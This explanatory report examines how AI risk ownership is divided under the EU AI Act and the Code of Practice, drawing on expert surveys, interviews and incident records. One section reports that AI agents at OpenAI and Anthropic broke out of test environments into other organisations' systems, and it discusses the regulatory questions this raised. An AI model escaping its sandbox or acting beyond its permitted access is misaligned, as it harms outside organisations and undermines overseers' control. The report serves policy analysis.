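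The final chapter keeps responsibility, resources and risk culture together, but it commits companies to promoting a healthy risk culture, which the second draft only encouraged. It is also more explicit about ownership. It accepts as sufficient an arrangement in which executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks their work creates, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Campos and colleagues proposed a similar division. Whoever runs the risky activity owns the risk, whether the remedy is a software filter or a new approval rule.

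The second draft set its clearest resource targets in the section on risk assessment. For the gravest risks, the engineering hours a company spent drawing out a model's full abilities in tests were to reach 75% of the hours spent on its largest internal project unrelated to safety. Larger companies were to devote 10% of research hours to exploratory safety research. Under the governance section, companies were to provide "adequate" or "sufficient" resources, with no figure given. The numerical targets were provisional and do not appear in the final chapter. If they had been kept, a safety team could have cited them to demand engineers, whereas a risk committee would have had to argue about what "sufficient" meant.

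### Gaps and overlaps in the draft

Some subjects appeared in both sections of the second draft. The technical section included requests for a whistleblower policy on security and a team to handle security breaches, and the governance section included commitments on whistleblowers and incident reporting. These overlaps look mostly harmless, since a company can write one policy to cover both sections, and the technical section referred to the governance commitment on whistleblowers.

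A more serious gap concerned who had the power to stop a model. The technical section required a company to describe the conditions for stopping and how it would decide, and referred to the governance commitment on responsibility. That commitment covered who manages and who oversees risk, but not who decides to stop. The final chapter closes only part of this gap. A company may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and it must explain to the AI Office how it made the decision, but it still chooses who decides.

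A single group might have left the same gap. The chairs had five weeks between the first and second drafts, and they acknowledged that they had focused more on refining individual commitments than on fitting them together. The drafters also wanted the commitment on responsibility to suit companies with different structures, which is a reason not to name one decision-maker for all of them.

The same company would have had to carry out all eleven commitments, whatever their label, and the same regulator would have reviewed them. The labels determined which experts wrote each measure, and perhaps how precise it was.

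### What a provider may leave to its customer

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, come closer to letting a technical judgement move the work. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and sets an order of remedies:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
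2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds suitable controls where appropriate.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

The same article limits this process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If an employer privately tells its recruiters to accept every ranking a system produces, the provider can do little beyond warning against it, so the employer's own duties have to cover the remaining risk.

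Article 14 applies a similar test to human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider identifies the oversight measures. It can build them in "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Because the article permits either kind of measure, feasibility alone does not determine which the provider must use, but Article 9 puts design first.

The provider is the first to judge what is feasible, and it has an interest in the answer because calling a control infeasible may shift the expense to its customer. Customers can refuse to buy a system that needs too much supervision, and an authority can later dispute the judgement. Still, a provider's claim about its technology can shift work from its own engineers to the customer's staff. This is close to the effect that labelling a risk technical or governance would have if labels decided who had to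 fix it, but the law ties the shift to feasibility rather than to a heading in a risk register.

Elsewhere the Act uses "technical and organisational measures" as a pair. Article 15 requires providers to take such measures to make a system resilient to errors, and Article 26 requires deployers to take them to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 17 also requires providers to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that covers testing and data as well as resources and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Providers and deployers therefore both have technical and organisational duties.

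### A hiring system, from provider to employer

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and finds in testing that the software places too many qualified people with career breaks near the bottom. The duties in this example are those set out in the Act.

| Stage | Measure | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Design (Article 9) | Retrain the system, which halves the number of wrong rankings | Provider's engineers |
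| Built-in oversight (Article 14) | Block every rejection of a person with a career break until a recruiter confirms it | Provider's engineers build the block; the employer's recruiters confirm |
| Information (Articles 9 and 13) | Explain how often errors remain and how to check for them | Provider |
| Staffing (Article 26) | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Employer |
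| Use (Article 26) | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Employer |

Suppose the employer receives 5,000 applications a month and the system recommends rejecting 3,500 of them. The provider could build a function that picks out the 400 most doubtful rejections for a recruiter to check. At three minutes each, this takes 20 hours a month. If the provider decides the function is not feasible and instructs the employer to check every rejection instead, the work takes 175 hours, more than one full-time job. The provider has then moved 155 hours of work a month onto the employer's payroll, although the applicants face the same risk.

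Article 26 leaves the employer free to organise its staff, but the employer cannot assign human oversight to a junior recruiter who has no authority to overrule the system's ranking. The provider must still design the system well, even if the employer staffs oversight badly.

Duties can also pass from the provider to the employer. Under Article 25, an employer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. If the employer's IT department retrained the system on the company's own hiring records, the employer might have to take over the design duties as well, and would then need engineers for work it had expected to buy.

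The Act's duties apply only if the ranking software counts as AI, which is itself a technical question. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes a grey area between AI and traditional software, such as simple statistical optimisation across several variables, and finds that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems do little to resolve it. If the software counts as traditional, it has no provider or deployer under the Act, but the employer would still have duties under equality and data protection law.

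### Dates and standards

None of the duties in the hiring example apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk systems embedded in products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The law firm White & Case explains that legislators separated these changes from a larger package and passed them quickly so that they would take effect before the original deadline.

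The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An employer that fails to supervise a hiring system does not yet breach Article 26, so for now the location of a fault matters more than usual. If it lies in a general-purpose model underneath the system, the model's provider already has duties that the Commission can enforce. However, the duty to mitigate applies only to the most capable models and only if the harm amounts to a systemic risk, which bias in one hiring tool probably would not.

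Late standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting technical standards for the high-risk rules since 2023. If a company follows an officially listed standard that covers a requirement, authorities will presume it complies with that requirement. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, was on quality management, the organisational duty in Article 17.

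The standards may also affect what work providers pass to deployers. Once a standard describes a workable way to build a control into a hiring system, a provider will find it harder to argue that the control is infeasible and that recruiters must do the checking instead.

### Which authority takes the case

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities, which check products sold in their countries, supervise most AI systems. When the same company provides both the model and the system built on it, Recital 161 of the Act assigns supervision to the AI Office to avoid overlapping powers. The amended *Article 75* makes the office "exclusively competent" for certain systems.

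The July amendment also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for AI under the EU's Machinery Regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.

| Case | Deciding fact | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model creates a systemic risk | It is a model | AI Office |
| A company sells a hiring system built on its own general-purpose model | One provider for both | AI Office |
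| A company sells a hiring system built on another company's model | Two providers | National market surveillance authority for the system; AI Office for the model |
| An industrial machine contains a high-risk AI system | It is machinery | National authorities that enforce the machinery rules |
| A research institute builds and uses a model solely for science | The purpose is scientific research | None under the Act |

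The column of deciding facts mentions neither "technical" nor "governance". In the second row, the AI Office would supervise the provider whether the problem was a poorly trained model or a missing approval procedure. In the third row, however, a second regulator becomes involved if an investigator traces the fault down to the underlying model. Ownership of the model also matters. If the hiring company replaced a bought-in model with its own, its regulator could change even if recruiters noticed no difference in the software.

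The authorities also differ in their powers and resources. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it may have little time for a problem assigned to it.

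### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and Google reported a similar incident in September. Whether the AI Office can act on such incidents depends on whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, analyses the provisions on both sides. Four of them matter most:

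- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and uses for nothing else.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
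- Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service.

"Putting into service" includes a company supplying a system for its own use in the Union. Pistillo uses this definition and Recital 97 to argue that the Act can cover a model that no customer uses. Developers usually give a model tools and permissions before they use it for serious work, which makes it part of a system. Once staff start using that system, the Act would treat the model as on the market.

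Pistillo reads the exemption for science narrowly. The model must have scientific research as its only purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. An agent that helps a company's engineers build its next commercial model would probably not qualify. But Pistillo would leave testing before a model's first internal use outside the Act's scope. On his reading, the Act covers an agent that already writes code for the company's staff, but not the same agent in a security test the week before they receive it. Both the testing period and the period of internal use before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

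His best argument is that the opposite reading, under which the Act excludes general-purpose models in internal use, would give the most capable and potentially most dangerous models the lightest rules. The Act could still apply to a weaker, specialised system that a company used in-house.

The argument from Recital 97 is weaker. Recitals explain a law's articles but cannot override them, a principle Pistillo uses to reject a broad research exemption in another recital. A company could use the same principle against him, because Article 3(63) excludes models that have not reached the market, and using a model in-house is not obviously a way of placing it on the market. The words "in the Union" are also a problem for the argument if a company uses the model only at its American offices. California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by explicitly mentioning internal use.

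The Commission instead told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the long first stage of its training, until its retirement. The final Code similarly allows a company to proceed with *development* only if it judges the risks acceptable. If a model is or will be on the EU market, its provider cannot ignore dangers that arise during testing.

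This argument works less well for a model that never reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's July incident, by the company's own account. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 may help, because they count everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission could therefore treat the research model as part of the life of a product on sale in Europe if both came from the same run, but would probably need an argument like Pistillo's if they came from separate runs.

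Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. An agent's escape probably doesn't count as such testing, even though the agent reaches the real world. The Act defines the testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, which sounds much more like a planned event than an accident.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

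By September 2026, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The following month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

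The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and the models' security, including whether they run in environments they cannot break out of. The Code's second draft treated external evaluation as a governance matter, monitoring as part of risk assessment, and security as a technical matter. The AI Office asked the same companies about all three. Each company presumably needed engineers, lawyers and managers to reply, however its own risk register labelled the incident.

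Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were still assessing the replies.

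How the break-ins are described could decide whether the AI Office has a case. If they were testing before release, Article 2(8) may put them beyond the Act. If they were failures to manage the risks of a model already within the Act, the Commission can investigate and fine the provider. The agents' actions are the same under both descriptions, but companies have an obvious reason to argue for the first and the regulator for the second. The outcome will also depend on when the model was in use, by whom and for what purpose, which officials can check.

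Lawyers disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend. Some told Euronews that the research exemption puts testing outside those powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, partly because the Act is product law and depends on concepts such as "placing on the market". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

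The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required after its models left their test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. The Commission therefore evidently thinks that at least some incidents in testing are reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, agree that OpenAI had to report the July break-in, but warn that future incidents may not qualify.

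Even where the AI Office can act, restricting a model's availability on the market may not solve the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model and was using another one. The next model might run in the same weak test environment. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a rule would make the company responsible for its testing conditions as well as for the model that escaped.

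Even if the exemption covers the tests, other laws may apply. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether a company could rely on this argument merely because it did not want its AI to escape, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

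## What surveys and interviews say about who owns a risk

The EU AI Act assigns most duties by a party's position in the supply chain. Surveys can test whether experts on AI risk would divide the work the same way, though the largest one asked about whole organisations, not departments. Interviews with AI staff show more clearly who does the work inside a company, but cover far fewer people.

### How 272 experts rated responsibility

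*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may change their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous ones. It ran between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The study used the 24 types of risk in MIT's AI risk repository. After the first round, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and other people's written reasons. Saeri had also led the study of 831 mitigations.

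For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The examples below come from Neil Thompson's slides in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*. Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

| Actor | Example |
|---|---|
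| Developer of general-purpose AI | OpenAI |
| Developer of specialised AI | Zest AI, for software that assesses loans |
| Deployer | JP Morgan, for its fraud detection |
| Infrastructure provider | Microsoft Azure |
| Governance actor | NIST or a state regulator |
| User | A business that uses Microsoft's Copilot |
| Affected stakeholder | Customers and the public |

In this study, a governance actor is one that makes or enforces laws, standards or guidelines. A company's compliance office or board therefore counts as part of the developer or deployer, even though the company's own risk register would put that work under governance.

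Responsibility had three components. *Obligation* is how far an actor should lead or start efforts to address the risk. *Capability* is how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so. *Causal influence* is how much it causes or contributes to the harm. Only obligation describes a duty to act. Causal influence is closer to blame, and an actor can cause a harm without being the best one to prevent it.

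The experts gave a single rating covering all three components. If a regulator had a strong obligation to act on misaligned models but few staff who could test one, one expert might rate it 5 for its obligation, another 2 for its lack of skills, and another 3 as a compromise. All of them would have followed the definition, and the published median would not show why they differed.

### Two actors with primary responsibility

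Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors received the same ratings on most of them. Affected stakeholders mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant said affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

The experts could call several actors "primarily responsible" for the same risk, so these ratings do not show whom they would choose if they could name only one owner. If every expert gave both the developer and the regulator a 5, they might still split evenly when made to choose between the two, or nearly all choose the developer. The mock jurors who divided 100% of the fault had to make this kind of trade-off, and so does anyone who fills in a register with one field for the owner.

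Saeri and colleagues say that when several actors share responsibility, each can add a safeguard that catches what another misses. But there is also a risk that none of them accepts responsibility, which is known as the problem of many hands. They recommend that developers and governance actors keep primary responsibility while others add further protection. They also warn that the protection from both groups could weaken together, because competition gives developers a reason to press governments for looser rules.

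The results are hard to apply inside a company. *Responsibility*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online version of the ratings, has a row for each risk and a column for each actor, and is meant to help organisations understand their role. A bank can look up what experts expect of deployers, but it still has to decide whether its engineers, risk department or board should do the work.

### Do the ratings follow the labels?

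If the experts had judged by label, they would have given developers high scores on technical risks, such as misaligned goals, security vulnerabilities and lack of robustness. They would have given governance actors high scores on governance failure and competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers or states leads to the release of unsafe systems. Each group would have scored much lower on the other's risks.

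The results rule out a division that sharp. Six of the 24 risks are social, economic or environmental, and if experts had exempted developers from all six, developers could not have received medians of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24. The labels could still have a smaller effect. If developers got a 5 for misalignment and a 4 for governance failure, and governance actors got the reverse, the ratings would follow the labels and still fit the overall pattern. "Nearly all" and "most" also allow for a few exceptions, and those could be the risks where a label matters.

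Nobody asked the experts to sort the risks into technical and governance ones, but they saw each risk's name and definition. Governance failure was defined as inadequate regulation and oversight, so experts would almost automatically give regulators a high rating on that risk. The rating for developers on the same risk is more informative, because the name does not suggest them.

Comparing risks partly means comparing different groups of people. 155 participants claimed expertise in governance failure, but only 68 did in competitive dynamics. People who specialise in regulation may expect more of regulators, whatever the risk is called.

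The written comments explain more about how experts reached their ratings:

| Risk | Usual label | Participants with expertise | One expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Technical | 125 | Governance actors are among those mainly responsible, because only they can efficiently defuse the race and impose strong safety requirements |
| Lack of robustness | Technical | 127 | Deployers must match the system to the use; developers must tell them its limits and make it more reliable |
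| Governance failure | Governance | 155 | AI companies are far more responsible to the extent that they lobby against regulation |
| Competitive dynamics | Governance | 68 | Developers could set up a joint insurer and police each other through it, with some encouragement from government |

The expert in the first row assigns a technical risk to governments, and the experts in the last two rows assign much of a governance risk to companies. They based this on what each actor could do about the cause. The researchers chose which comments to publish partly for their distinct reasoning, so the comments do not show how common these views were.

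Experts could also choose different owners for the same risk because they had different causes in mind. One participant would hold users more responsible for discrimination than developers of general-purpose models. This participant compared the technology to a knife, which a manufacturer cannot make safe without making it useless, and argued that nobody can trace a case of bias to a particular training choice. Another participant held cloud providers highly responsible because many developers switch on the provider's bias detection and trust it, and because the provider's prices affect how much extra checking developers can afford.

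The comments on inequality and job losses divide in a similar way. One expert argued that call centres that replace their workers with chatbots are responsible for those workers, rather than the chatbots' makers, just as nobody expects makers of solar cells to look after coal miners. Another, from an AI start-up, assigned high responsibility to cloud providers, which had favoured their large existing customers when computing hardware was scarce. All four comments support Stone's argument that explaining the cause of a problem identifies who must act. They also suggest that a risk's category alone is a weak guide to who owns it, since people who agreed on the category chose different owners.

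The panel also expected mitigation to reduce the governance risk at least as much as the technical one. With no new safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17% for both competitive dynamics (the governance risk) and misalignment (the technical risk). From that shared starting point, the estimates fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 9% for misalignment if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The scenario did not specify what these efforts would be or how companies and governments would divide them, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

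In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on models cannot resolve risks that arise from market structure, such as concentrated power and job losses. They say these risks belong to competition policy and labour protection "rather than developer safety teams". This judgement about remedies is compatible with a high rating for developers, since a company can contribute heavily to a problem that only a legislature can solve.

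### How much the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and enough of them chose the median itself. The methods section defines "enough" as more than 60%, but the supplement defines it as more than 50%. If 55% of experts rate an actor 4, 20% rate it 3, 20% rate it 5 and 5% rate it 2, there is a consensus under the 50% rule but not under the 60% rule. Even under the 60% rule, a consensus can include some experts who consider the actor "moderately" responsible and others who consider it "primarily" responsible.

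Participants agreed most on who bears primary responsibility and less on who bears a moderate share. The researchers think the disagreement about moderate shares is largely a matter of values. For example, more data would not settle whether a cloud provider should answer for harm from many interacting AI agents, because that depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes. A label seems most likely to influence judgments about moderate responsibility, because people without a firm view may rely on what the label suggests.

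The panel also included few people from the organisations it assigned the most work. Of the 227 participants who reported their type of employer, 156 were at universities or other research organisations, 12 were in government and 9 were at frontier AI companies. An academic can give a developer a 5 without having to do any of the resulting work. A manager at that developer would have to find the staff, and so might rate the company lower or argue that its customers should do more. The study did not publish ratings by employer, which could have shown whether people shift responsibility away from their own organisation.

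The method may also have created some of the agreement. Anonymity reduces the pressure to follow prominent colleagues, but participants still saw what the majority thought before they rated again. In later rounds, their previous answers were already filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

### When the survey names the owner

An older survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four systemic risks if providers of large general-purpose models carried it out. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The survey specified in advance that providers would act, so it did not ask the experts who should.

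| Measure | Nearest label | Experts who agreed it would work, across the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | Governance | 70–91% |
| Outside audits before release | Both | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Governance | 66–75% |
| Board risk committees, chief risk officers and similar structures | Governance | 59–79% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | Technical | 51–84% |

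The experts supported the organisational measures about as much as the filter, though their support for the filter varied more from risk to risk. At least 91% of them considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. A company that accepted these judgements would have no reason to leave everything to its engineers, or to use a risk committee in place of a filter.

However, the experts surveyed had to assume that the law required the measures, that companies carried them out well and that competent regulators supervised them. Those assumptions remove most of the difficulties a risk owner faces. A risk committee may look effective in the results because the experts had to assume that executives would listen to it. Only about 8% of the experts came from industry, so few had to make such a committee work.

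### Responsibility without the incentive

People can agree on who should act even when that actor has little reason to do so. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that those best placed to reduce the risks are not the most likely to suffer from them, and that competition limits how much developers and governments will invest in safety. A developer that delays a product bears the loss from the delay, while other people get most of the benefit of greater safety.

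Thompson compares each actor's responsibility with its vulnerability. He suspects that actors with high responsibility and low vulnerability underinvest. Developers don't fit this description neatly, because the experts typically rated their vulnerability 3 or 4 out of 5. They can lose money through lawsuits, fines and damage to their reputation, even if they suffer less than the public. Actors with low responsibility and high vulnerability depend on others, and members of the public fit this description well.

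The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers is insufficient. It suggests regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements to make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. These governance remedies would work partly by giving companies a financial reason to fund technical ones. For example, a new fine for leaking personal data could lead a company to increase its security team's budget without changing the risk's category in its risk register.

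### What AI staff describe

Interviews suggest that most people at a company responsible for a problem can think it is not theirs. David Widder and Dawn Nafus, in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think it was within their power, ability or responsibility to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. Engineers build AI systems from modules that other people made, and they tended to leave dealing with harms to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain, or to lower-status staff.

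This contrasts sharply with the Delphi panel, which rated developers highly on a combination of obligation, capability and influence. Both can be right, because a company may have all three while each of its engineers controls one component and has no authority over how customers use the finished product. The important boundary in these interviews was between modules, and it can separate two groups of engineers who agree that a fault is technical. Iyer's scenario of two teams and an unnoticed model update has the same structure.

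Giving the work to a specialist does not necessarily solve this. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) examines technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention from teams that prioritised launching products. Their companies rewarded measurable results, but ethical improvements were often not measurable, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a concern could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

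A governance label could assign a problem to someone who cannot solve it. For example, an ethics specialist who is made responsible for a biased hiring model can document the bias and ask for a delay, but the product manager controls the launch date and the engineers' time. The risk register would list an owner, but the company could still release the model unchanged.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues found similar obstacles when they interviewed 26 industry practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and their performance measures did little to reward people for preventing harm. Such pressure could also affect whether a risk is labelled technical or governance, since a press story may bring in lawyers and communications staff to handle what had been an engineering problem.

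All of these interviews predate the widespread use of AI agents at work. The researchers spoke to small groups of people who were willing to talk, some of whom may have overstated how little power they had. None of the researchers varied the label on a problem to see who would take it on. The interviews are most useful for explaining why the work may not get done even after an owner is named, however that owner is chosen.

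### Who has the job and who has the money

Surveys of companies cover more organisations but ask simpler questions. *The State of AI* (2025) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in July 2024 with 1,491 participants in 101 countries. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% named the board. On average, two leaders shared the task. The answers don't show whether a chief executive decides each week which risks to accept or signs a policy once a year.

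The *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2024) from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, found that 69% of the chief privacy officers surveyed had also taken on responsibility for AI governance. These officers already dealt with personal data, impact assessments and regulators, so companies may have chosen them because they had the most relevant experience. But a survey of privacy officers will find AI governance in privacy departments more often than a survey of security chiefs would.

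Neither figure measures how much money came with the job. A privacy officer who gained ten staff and one who gained only a new line in a job description would both count among the 69%. A department can also own a risk while the product team keeps the budget and decides how much protection to buy.

Public documents have the same limitation. Thompson describes a review of how more than 150 companies respond to AI risks. The researchers found about 13,000 public documents on AI, such as annual reports and responsible AI policies, with between 1 and 16 relevant ones for each company. They match passages in these documents to the 24 risks. For example, a paragraph on how criminals use AI in scams may count as a response to the risk of fraud, whether the company has a large team working on fraud or no team at all. Thompson lists what organisations do privately as a gap, and proposes surveying them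 about it.

Such a survey could ask about specific cases instead of general arrangements. For each of the last ten AI risks in its register, a company could report who wrote the entry, which category it received, who accepted ownership, who approved the spending and how much was spent. It could also report whether the owner changed, and whether the category changed before or after that. If technical entries had engineering owners but a finance or product executive usually approved the money, counting owners would misrepresent who decides. People answering from dated records would also be less likely to describe how the process is supposed to work instead of what happened.

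## What collections of incidents and investigations show

Records of real failures can show what people did about a problem, whereas surveys mostly show what people think someone should do. Most public records of AI failures come from news stories, which seldom report who repaired the system or who paid. Hospitals and railways keep better records, and researchers in those fields have traced incidents from the recorded cause to the remedy.

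### Official responses to AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. People submit news reports, and editors review them. Its founders hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used it to study what people do after a failure. They downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a "response", and compared similar incidents with and without such a report.

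The editors meant the tag for official acknowledgements by a developer or deployer, but only 5 of the 163 reports they had tagged fit that definition. (The paper also says 5 out of 64, but only 163 agrees with its statement that 97% of the tagged reports do not qualify.) The other reports contained comments that journalists or regulators had obtained privately, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. Microsoft wrote one of the official responses after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of launch. In these responses, the companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

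Many of the private-sector comments blamed someone else. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said an outside supplier had given assurances that humans wrote them. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that customers could tailor it to their own practice. The developer was recasting a fault in the model as a failure to configure it, which hospital staff would have to fix, though the reply doesn't show that any hospital accepted that work.

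### Known and unknown culprits

The database identifies both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of incidents. One might expect these incidents to get more responses, because there is someone to hold to account. Richards and colleagues found no such pattern:

| Developer and deployer | Share of all 962 incidents | Share of the 48 incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
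| Neither known | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 4% of the incidents in the first row had a tagged response, compared with about 15% in the second. The responses in the second row came from people other than the culprits, because an unknown culprit cannot issue an official statement. The comparison therefore measures public reaction more than whether culprits answer for what they did. Timing may also contribute to the difference, because editors began tagging responses in 2023 and deepfakes, which account for 80% of the incidents in the second row, are probably more common among recent incidents.

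One of these incidents involved AI-generated nude images of students at a high school in New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, the police investigated, and state and federal legislators worked on new laws. Richards and colleagues note that legislation after deepfake incidents focuses almost entirely on the perpetrators, and that public debate overlooks how social media companies help to hide them. This fits Stone's theory of causal stories, in which the platform has to do little if people accept that a malicious individual caused the harm.

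Who is harmed may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Large technology companies had to engage where a regulator had jurisdiction over harm to users. Richards and colleagues call the evidence on harmed organisations tentative. If the pattern is real, a victim's power and the existing law affect who acts, regardless of whether the fault is technical or organisational.

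Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot show that blame can move from the human driver to the company while the technology stays much the same. After several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists asked why the company was allowed to sell an unfinished system. One article stressed that the crash it covered was the third of its kind. This made the article closer to the "thematic" news stories that led viewers in Iyengar's experiments to blame general conditions.

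Richards and colleagues warn that the database is not a representative sample. It relies on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events, and a few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of these contributors said they stopped working on an incident when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. The researchers therefore compared similar incidents and made no claims about how common each kind is.

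Each incident's entry in the database lists the developer, the deployer and the harmed parties, but has no field for the cause, the remedy or who is responsible for the remedy. This is the database's main limitation for studying labels, because researchers can't use the listed fields to check whether problems blamed on a model were assigned to engineers.

### Two steps from a category to a remedy

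The category given to a risk may influence which cause an investigator records, and the recorded cause may then influence which remedy the organisation carries out.

Suppose that investigators who start from a governance category record an organisational cause in 70% of incidents, and those who start from a technical category do so in 30%. Suppose also that organisations carry out an organisational remedy for 60% of organisational causes and 40% of technical ones. These figures are invented. The proportion of incidents that end in an organisational remedy is then

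governance category: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54

technical category: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.46.

A 40-percentage-point gap in the recorded causes shrinks to 8 points in the remedies. If organisations chose remedies without regard to the recorded cause, the gap in remedies would disappear, even if the category had strongly shaped the investigation. The calculation assumes that the category affects the remedy only through the recorded cause, which would be false if, for example, a manager read only the heading of an investigation and forwarded it to the matching department.

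### How investigators arrive at a cause

Investigation manuals contain assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight of them in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. All eight were based on the idea that accidents result from chains of cause and effect, and they generally listed people, technology, organisation and information as factors to consider. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions in the manual they use. By this reasoning, a company whose incident form covers only the model, its data and its tools will seldom record understaffing as a cause.

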